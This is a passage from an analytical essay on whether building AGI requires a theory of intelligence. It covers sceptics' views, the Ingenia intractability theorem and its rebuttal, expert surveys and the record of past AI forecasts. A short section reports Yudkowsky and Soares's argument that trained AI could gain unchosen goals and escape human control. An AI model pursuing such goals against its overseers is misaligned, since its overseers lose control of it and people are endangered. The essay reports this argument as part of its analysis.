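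How much this loosens the brake depends on what work remains. Allen and Greaves argued that each advance requires more specialised knowledge, and one model can draw on more specialities than any person. That should help with programming and routine experiments. It helps less if the remaining fifth is deciding what to try, or noticing that everybody has misunderstood the problem. A system could also speed up the building of AI without adding much to anyone's understanding of it, which would widen the gap between the two.

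### What the sceptics say now

Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports the view of Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means, and wants to study it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to its questioners' small, unconscious movements, and that it failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

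Recent evidence supports Mitchell. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that gain for an unchanged model, so a test score evidently measures the model and the setup together. But this shows that a test can understate a system's ability as well as overstate it. ARC-AGI-3 also has some of the controls that exposed Clever Hans, because its games are new, their rules are hidden and ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for scoring. A machine that solves these games by methods unlike ours has still solved them. Its methods matter if they fail on other tasks, and only further tests of the kind Mitchell proposes could show whether they do.

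LeCun is now sceptical of language models, though he still favours building first. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports his view that language models are not intelligent, because intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. He quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

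He said this before Astra appeared, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing it. If intelligence is what you do when nobody has told you the rules, Astra did it in fewer moves than most people. LeCun could reply that Chollet's definition also takes into account how much practice a system has already had, and Astra had trained on far more material than a person could read in many lifetimes. This is a fair reply, and the result does not show that anyone has matched a child's ability to learn from little. But "without any prior training" is too strict, since adults also bring decades of experience to a new game. At about the same time, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, made the more limited criticism that models still could not learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. OpenAI says that one of its models has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding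 problem in mathematics. If the proof is correct, it counts against his claim about breakthroughs.

Marcus complains that these systems are unreliable. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he said that they often have problems with things unlike those they were trained on, which he had been writing about since 1998. His examples included a model that drew five hands when asked for three, and wiring diagrams that might kill anyone who trusted them. He also thought that the gains from larger models were running out, and called GPT-5 "just okay".

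Scores from the following year count against that last prediction. Results on the unfamiliar games also make it harder to claim that these systems fail whenever they face something outside their training. But a system can have a high average score and still be unreliable. If it gets 99 percent of 1,000 weekly jobs right, ten are still wrong, and the user has to check all 1,000 unless there is some way to tell which ten. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. Thompson's circuit had the same weakness, since it worked perfectly at the temperatures it had been exposed to and gave wrong results outside that range.

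Marcus favours hybrid systems with separate parts for separate jobs, and Astra's behaviour gives this view some support. In the games, it described the objects and rules in a compact notation of its own. In another setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs to find routes through a maze and predict guards' movements. Nobody had built these explicit rules into it, so Sutton could cite the same result in support of his own view.

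His argument is the most serious of the three for anyone who wants to use these machines, but it doesn't defend step 2 as it stands. It suggests a weaker version, in which people can build a capable system without understanding it but can't make it dependable. Engineering history gives this version some support, and the benchmark scores don't refute it.

### One premise, opposite conclusions

Some people are reassured by how little we understand intelligence, and others are alarmed. The Algorithmic Bridge compared neuroscience and AI to physics before Galileo and Newton, and concluded that trying to reach human-level machines through trial and error and more computing power was "a fool's errand". On this view, AGI is far away because the science it needs hardly exists.

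Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also start from this lack of understanding. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that modern AI is grown, not crafted, because engineers run the training but do not design the result. Training rewards outward behaviour, and many different inner goals could produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar kept them alive, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no nourishment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine much cleverer than people to have goals that nobody chose and to be able to achieve them. They name no year, but think such a machine could come soon.

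Both sides accept that nobody knows the principles of intelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge adds step 2 and infers a long delay. Yudkowsky and Soares reject step 2 and add a different premise, that people must understand such a machine before they can control it. The progress of 2026 is evidence against step 2, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares on timing but does not establish their premise about control. People bred wolves into dogs thousands of years before they knew about genes, and most dogs are safe. But the breeders were cleverer than the dogs, could see which ones were dangerous and had thousands of years to correct their mistakes.

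OpenAI has already faced a mild form of the problem. According to Live Science, it built Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, but abandoned the planned release because it could not make the model safe enough to sell.

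## Is there a proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data?

Even if engineers can do without a theory of intelligence, they still need a training method that finishes in a reasonable time. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues claim to have proved that no such method can exist for human-like intelligence. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes creating such intelligence as "intrinsically computationally intractable". If they are right, the sceptic no longer needs step 2, because learning from data would fail however well anyone understood intelligence.

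### What makes a problem intractable

Suppose a warehouse has n boxes, each with a weight that runs to many digits. A clerk can find out whether any two boxes weigh the same by comparing every pair, which takes fewer than n² comparisons. The clerk could find out whether some selection of boxes weighs exactly one tonne by trying every selection. There are 2ⁿ selections, because each box is either in or out. The last column assumes a computer that checks a billion selections a second.

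| Boxes (n) | n² | 2ⁿ | Time to try all 2ⁿ selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | About a million | A thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | About 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | About 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more boxes in the same time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and intractable otherwise.

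Cleverer methods exist for the one-tonne problem, but the running time of every known method still grows explosively in the worst case. The problem belongs to a family called NP, in which a proposed answer is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

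### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, b. Both are strings of ones and zeros, and a situation is n digits long. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a source called the distribution D, and must produce a program A that is no longer than some limit K and satisfies

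Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset that is human-like in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour chosen at random would be human-like. The margin ε may shrink as the length n of the situation grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. With n at 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program has to succeed only 1.01 percent of the time. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to produce such a program on every attempt, only with a non-negligible probability.

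The other conditions also make the task easier. The data contain no errors, Dr Ingenia may use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a kind of computation. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard in real life.

### How the proof works

They prove that this learning problem is intractable by showing that a fast way to solve it would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be NP-hard. They call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

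In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies examples that each pair a string of n digits with a 0 or a 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this task is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different.

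Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always met the low bar. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the examples, treating each string as a "situation" and each 0 or 1 as a "behaviour".
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

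The method must eventually find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and it can't find one otherwise. The test in step 2 is also quick. On 40,000 new examples, a program that is right 51 percent of the time gets about 20,400 right, while guessing typically gets within 100 or so of 20,000. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

The theorem depends on an unproved conjecture, as nearly all results of this kind do. The conjecture is that even algorithms that make random choices can't solve NP-hard problems quickly. This is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and the theorem needs it because the procedure uses random samples. Few experts doubt the conjecture, and the serious objections to the theorem are about other things.

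### Whose behaviour is it?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the argument fails at Step 1 of the procedure, which uses arbitrary strings in place of human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two ways. In their description of the problem, D is the distribution of what people do, but in their proof, the learning method has to work for any distribution that a fast program could generate. They have shown that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already believed, but not that human behaviour is among the things no method can learn.

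Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would apply to tasks that machines can already learn. The mathematics stays the same if "situation" is replaced with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", so the proof would imply that learning to label the pictures in ImageNet is intractable, although networks have done this well since 2012. His simpler example is learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The argument would apply equally to this task, even though a beginner could write the program and a learning method can find it easily.

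The difference is that real data have structure. A person playing chess almost never makes an illegal move, and neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours. A learning method that starts with suitable assumptions can ignore the vast number of possibilities that break such patterns. Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability, an NP-hard problem in which every condition in a list must be made true at once. The problem is intractable in general, but there is a fast method if each condition mentions only two statements. The difficulty of the general problem therefore doesn't show that a particular case is hard.

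This also undermines the claim that real life can only be harder than Dr Ingenia's task. Perfect data make the task easier, but having to cope with every possible distribution makes it much harder, and van Rooij and colleagues don't show that the benefit of perfect data outweighs this difficulty.

I think this objection defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that human-like intelligence can be learned from data. Guerzhoy says that nobody has shown human behaviour to be learnable.

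### Could someone repair the proof?

The journal that published van Rooij and colleagues' paper has since accepted Guerzhoy's reply, but they do not appear to have published a detailed answer to it. The closest is van Rooij's earlier point on social media that D is not completely arbitrary, because a fast process must be able to generate it. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement excludes too little. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a message into a short code, is fast to compute, but nobody knows how to learn one from examples of its output. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

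A defender could say that it does, because a person with pen and paper can follow any recipe, including the recipe for a hash function. Guerzhoy responds that learning might then be easy if the examples included the working or the data contained the recipe. It would be hard if someone deliberately hid both, but then we would learn little from the failure, because a person shown only the scrambled codes couldn't work out the recipe either.

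A full repair of the proof would have to show that some known hard problem can be recast as the problem of predicting real human behaviour, which would require an exact mathematical description of that behaviour. Sceptics cite our ignorance about the mind as a reason why nobody can build one, but the same ignorance prevents them from proving that nobody can.

The proof would also have to deal with the assumptions built into particular learning methods. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reported a talk in which van Rooij and colleagues' theorem included the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification is important because engineers choose designs such as convolution for the assumptions they contain. Children presumably have some helpful assumptions too. They learn to behave like people in a few years and from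 limited experience, so some combination of starting point and experience must be enough.

### The limit on the program's length

The proof has another gap, concerning K. In Hirahara's construction, a perfect short program, when one exists, follows a simple rule that adds up certain of the n digits and reports whether the total is odd or even. Hirahara notes that finding a rule that fits the examples is easy with Gaussian elimination, the method schools teach for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job.

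Writing down which of the n digits to add takes n bits, one for each digit. If Dr Ingenia's program could be a little longer than that, algebra would solve all these cases. They are hard only when K is less than about n, so that the whole program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Large language models are at the other extreme. Kimi K2's trillion weights take up far more space than any text it can read at once.

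Learning arbitrary functions is probably intractable even without a length limit, because otherwise much of modern cryptography would be insecure. But the security of that cryptography is a stronger assumption than the one the theorem uses, and Hirahara describes serious obstacles to proving the version without a length limit from P ≠ NP alone. That version would still only be about arbitrary functions.

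### What follows for machines

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one broad ability such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people don't test them rigorously enough. They also argue that engineers could not build the abilities separately and then join them up, because if both steps were tractable, the whole task would be too.

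Even a sound theorem would not support all this. Intractability describes how the number of steps grows with n, but it doesn't specify when n is too large for a method to be practical. A method that needs 2 to the power n/1,000,000 steps is intractable by definition, yet it takes only 1,024 steps when n is ten million. Engineers also don't need a method guaranteed to work in every case. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls AGI inevitable should give a reason to expect the search to succeed, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success unlikely.

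Their low bar also makes the theorem easier to test than they may have intended. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model discussed earlier, typically gave the right next word piece a probability of about one in seven, whereas a random choice from its vocabulary would have been right less than once in ten thousand tries. Producing text is only one kind of human behaviour, but the model's advantage over chance is far more than negligible. Language models also usually predict the next word better when they have more of the preceding text, which counts against the possible defence that this advantage must disappear in longer and more complicated situations.

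The theorem is also about whether a machine resembles people, not how capable it is. A chess program can beat every grandmaster while making moves no human would consider. High scores on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't refute the claim that AI systems are unlike us. Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not rule out a machine that did most human work differently from how people do it.

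Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that the assumption P ≠ NP creates a problem for anyone who uses it to argue against thinking machines in general. If no physical process can produce language users in a feasible time, then our own existence was an extremely improbable accident. This is less of a problem for van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem covers only learning from examples, and evolution had no examples of human behaviour to learn from. Guerzhoy credits them with writing their argument as mathematics, which let him find the mistake. He thinks many other doubts about language models, including some of LeCun's, are also claims about what such models can learn from a feasible amount of data, but few have been stated precisely enough to check.

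### What follows for the study of minds

The theorem takes up only half of the paper. The other half is about psychology, where some researchers now use AI systems as models of human thought, or even in place of human volunteers. Van Rooij and colleagues object to a view they call makeism, which has up to three parts:

- it is possible to build a mind in a computer;
- building one would be enough to explain it;
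- on the strongest version, nobody can explain a mind without building one.

They want psychologists to keep the older idea that thinking is a form of computation, and to use it to make theories exact. A theorist would state what problem an ability solves, much as Marr recommended, and then work out mathematically what follows. Researchers would use simulations as thought experiments to show how something could work, without mistaking the simulation for the thing itself.

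Their main reason for caution follows from Marr's levels, since different procedures and different hardware can produce the same behaviour. If ten procedures can sort a pack of cards and five kinds of machine can carry out each one, a sorted pack has fifty possible explanations, and looking at the cards won't eliminate any of them.

Computer science can rule out some theories of how people think. Suppose a theory says that a person who hears surprising news considers every combination of 100 beliefs and keeps the most consistent one. No brain can check all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so the theory must be wrong as stated. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend looking for the smallest change that makes such a theory tractable while keeping its main idea. This is good advice, and it also applies to their own theorem. People do learn to act like people, so when a formal version of that task is intractable,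 it is natural to suspect that the formal version is too general.

Most of this advice holds even without the theorem. A network that matches human behaviour may work quite differently inside, as comparisons between networks and brains have shown, and a working copy of something is not an explanation of it. So the second part of makeism is wrong even if the first is right.

Without the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues have no basis for claiming that AI systems *must* be decoys, or that anyone who finds an AI very human-like can't have tested it critically enough. A researcher who accepted the second claim could never discover a system that really was human-like. Whether a particular system resembles people in some respect is a question for experiments, and some systems may turn out to be useful models.

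Van Rooij is still concerned about the dangers. In 2026 she and Olivia Guest published "Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", and Radboud University quotes her as saying that good science is slow and "we can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code". *The New Associationism* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It accepts that AI systems differ profoundly from human minds, but points out that psychologists have no well-developed theory of how people learn, and asks what they could find out if today's systems proved to be useful models. The Ingenia Theorem does not show that this would be a waste of time.

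## What do researchers believe, and how have earlier predictions turned out?

Nobody seems to have run a large survey asking researchers whether science knows the principles of intelligence. Several groups have asked AI researchers what machines will be able to do and by when, and one has asked neuroscientists how brains store memories and when somebody will emulate a brain. The answers are only indirect evidence about whether intelligence is understood, because a person can expect machines to do every job by 2040 and still expect that nobody will be able to explain how they do it.

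### Is more of the same enough?

Sceptics often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published with a panel's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The organisers asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76 percent of respondents called it unlikely or very unlikely. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked in academia, 19 percent worked in companies and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder, 53 percent came from North America.

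The question covered every current approach, although people sometimes report the result as a verdict on language models. It was also only about whether scaling would be enough, so a respondent who thought the field needed one modest new idea would have given the same answer as one who thought AGI was centuries away. Since then, companies have relied much more on rewarding models for solving problems. That might count as scaling up the approaches of 2024 or as a new approach, so the 76 percent could claim to have been right after almost any outcome.

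The news site Cybernews put a similar question to 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), says that 52.4 percent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* says that 69.6 percent expected superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than the best human experts, to need a breakthrough.

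The difference between 76 percent and 52 percent doesn't show that researchers are changing their minds, though they may be, because Cybernews asked different people a different question. It had only 103 respondents, so its figure could easily be off by ten points even if it had chosen them at random. Another 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists, under a definition that requires a machine to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

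A breakthrough can also be an invention rather than a principle of intelligence. The transformer was a breakthrough in 2017, although its inventors had no theory of why it worked so well. A researcher can expect another invention like it without believing that anyone must understand the mind first.

### When will machines do everything?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers when they expect advanced AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The answers date from December 2024,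 but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026.

Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined answers in each round gave an even chance:

| Round | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
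|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecasts in the last two columns should be close together, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. Yet in the latest round, researchers predicted that machines would reach the occupations milestone 56 years after the tasks one. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers do not know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording may explain part of it. People may think of proofs and programs when asked about "every task", but of nurses and plumbers when asked about "every occupation".

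Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance by a given year. Answers to the second question have tended to imply later dates, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting a single year. It summarizes the 2023 answers, for tasks and occupations together, as a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

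The choice of respondents could bias these results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. But according to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think that because the leading AI companies now publish less, the survey probably underrepresented their researchers, who had seen models that nobody else had.

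Over eight years, researchers' forecast date for every task moved 19 years earlier. This is what one would expect if progress kept surprising them, although they could also be following a change of mood.

### What the 2050 forecast means

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, who have made unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Its main AGI question described a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

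The institute asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80 percent. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Because of the condition, it is misleading to say that "experts expect AGI by 2050." An expert who held all of these median views would put the chance of AGI at 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The chance would reach 50 percent somewhere in the late 2050s. Much also depends on the definition, which is so demanding that a machine could fail to meet it by being mediocre at architecture.

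Panelists were also predicting what other panelists would say, which is not quite the same as predicting what machines will do. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded an earlier result after a critic made this point, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. If the disputes over definitions described earlier continue, AGI could exist for a long time before a panel agrees that it does.

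A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### When do neuroscientists expect to emulate a brain?

In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and two colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists, including specialists in memory. As mentioned earlier, most respondents (70.5 percent) thought that synapses hold long-term memories. They did not agree on which finer details matter.

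They were also unsure how much a preserved brain could reveal. The median respondent gave about a 40 percent chance that someone could in theory recover a memory from the brain's structure alone, and about the same chance that someone could build a working emulation from a preserved brain. Their median dates for emulating a whole brain were:

- worm: 2045
- mouse: 2065
- human: 2125

This survey comes closest to asking what neuroscientists understand. They disagree about which features of a synapse hold a memory, so they evidently haven't finished explaining memory. But the dates they predicted are for copying brains, and people could make a good copy without knowing the principles by which a brain works. The respondents had never seen an emulation of any animal, so they had no past successes from which to judge how long one would take. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of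 preserving people's brains in the hope of reviving them later. Neuroscientists who find that idea interesting may have been more likely to reply, though this doesn't make their answers wrong.

The two professions' dates look odd side by side. The median neuroscientist expected a worm emulation in 2045, but AI researchers thought machines would probably do every task better than people by 2042, and those tasks presumably include emulating worms. By the other measure in the same AI survey, machines would not be able to take over every occupation, including neuroscience, until 2098. Probably neither group was thinking much about the other's subject. Still, the answers suggest that few of these AI researchers expected to reach human-level machines by copying a human brain, which the neuroscientists expected to happen eighty years after the worm emulation.

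### How the confident have done

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had good reason to be confident in 1957. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, he had just built a program that proved theorems in logic. In a speech that November he predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem;
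- a computer would write music that critics valued;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after the speech. In 1996 a program solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. Critics still argue about the music. Psychologists use computer models, but most of their theories are not programs.

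In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were nowhere near that.

The chess forecast is the most interesting of these because it came true and still showed that a machine can play well without explaining how people think. Simon expected programs to play well by thinking somewhat as people do, and hoped they would explain human thought. The machine that won in 1997 examined about 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster considers a few moves at a time, and it taught psychologists very little about human thinking.

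Kurzweil's record is similarly split. His 2010 forecast about the brain has a target date of around 2030, and given the state of neuroscience, it looks unlikely to come true under any strict reading. If most of the neuroscientists in the 2025 survey are right, nobody will have emulated even a worm by then, though that is a different achievement from the one he forecast. Markram's promise of a human brain within ten years has already failed.

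Kurzweil's predictions about machines have turned out better. In 1990 he correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass a strict Turing test, fooling judges who question it in writing for hours. The bet is still open. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which people chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character. The participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's forecast no longer looks foolish, although a five-minute test is much easier than the one the bet requires.

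Kurzweil's overall accuracy is harder to establish. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and found 86 percent correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a similar list to volunteers, they judged fewer than half true. Much of the difference comes from loose wording, which was also Novella's complaint about the "basic principles."

### How the doubters have done

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon's optimism in a 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", more than fifty years before Rahimi also compared AI to alchemy. Dreyfus argued that people don't act by following rules. A driver or a nurse, for example, sees what matters through long experience. He also argued that a program that relied on rules would need further rules to decide which ones applied. He compared the field's early successes to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the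 moon.

AI researchers mocked Hubert Dreyfus, particularly after he lost to an MIT chess program in 1967. He had written that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and he protested that he had only been describing the programs of the time. But he was right about the main approach to AI at the time. Programs built from hand-written rules stayed brittle, and decades of work on giving them common sense had disappointing results.

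Dreyfus's argument is much weaker when applied to every machine. A neural network follows rules of arithmetic, but nobody writes rules for the task it learns, so the regress of rules does not arise. In 1992 he conceded that networks escaped some of his objections, but he still thought that a machine might need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do. Language models have neither, yet they now translate well, a task he had listed among the hard problems.

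Doubters who offered no theory have also been wrong about how long progress would take. In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took nineteen.

Allen and Greaves made the more cautious forecast that people would still be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near, which nobody can check yet. Their reasoning about software has already failed, but their doubts about brain science have held up much better. AI Impacts wanted comparable measures of progress. AI researchers now have several rough ones, but neuroscientists still have none that measure understanding.

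These examples are a poor basis for judging whether enthusiasts or doubters are more reliable, because spectacularly wrong forecasts become famous and accurate ones are rarely quoted. Still, this small collection suggests that enthusiasts did worst when they predicted that science would explain the mind, and doubters did worst when they assumed that machines couldn't do what science hadn't explained.

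### Have experts been too slow?

Recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A forecast from the spring 2026 survey was nearly reached before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About five-sixths of the improvement that the median expert expected over eight months had appeared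 in less than three weeks.

In an earlier tournament, which the institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3 percent and AI experts at 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. The superforecasters, despite their general skill at forecasting, were further off than the AI experts.

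These underestimates don't justify bringing every expert date forward. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, but no robot could do so in 2022. Benchmarks tend to use problems whose answers a computer can check, and those are also the easiest to train on. The underestimates are therefore good evidence about tests of mathematics and programming, weaker evidence about folding laundry, and almost no evidence about when anyone will understand the cortex.

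### Whose opinion counts on what?

Myers knew far more about cells than Kurzweil did, and his opinion on what a protein does in a neuron should carry more weight. That knowledge supports step 1 of the sceptical argument. To conclude that machines are a long way off, a biologist also needs step 2, and studying dendrites for twenty years doesn't show how often engineers have succeeded without a theory. A historian of the steam engine may know more about that.

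AI engineers have the opposite difficulty. They can often predict how doubling a network's training data will change its error, and they learn within months whether they were right. This is real expertise, but not about minds. In the 1957 speech Simon also announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". He had excellent evidence that his program could prove theorems, but rather little that it did so by anything like human thought. Psychologists who design controlled experiments are better placed to judge such claims, as Pfungst showed with the horse.

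AI builders can also misjudge the work they expect machines to take over. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because networks would outperform them within five years. He knew networks about as well as anyone, and they did become good at reading many scans. But his mistake was partly about radiology, since radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide which scan to order. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring them.

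Researchers' forecasts also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about machines that speed up AI research. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading AI companies. The company researchers may have seen unpublished results, joined because they already believed in rapid progress, or found it easier to believe in because they owned shares. Interviews with 25 people cannot distinguish between these explanations.

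Nobody has a good record of predicting when a principle will be discovered. Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether it rained, but scientists who predict when the brain will be understood usually retire before their predictions can be checked. Even when a prediction comes due, people may disagree about what would have counted as success, as Kurzweil's case shows.
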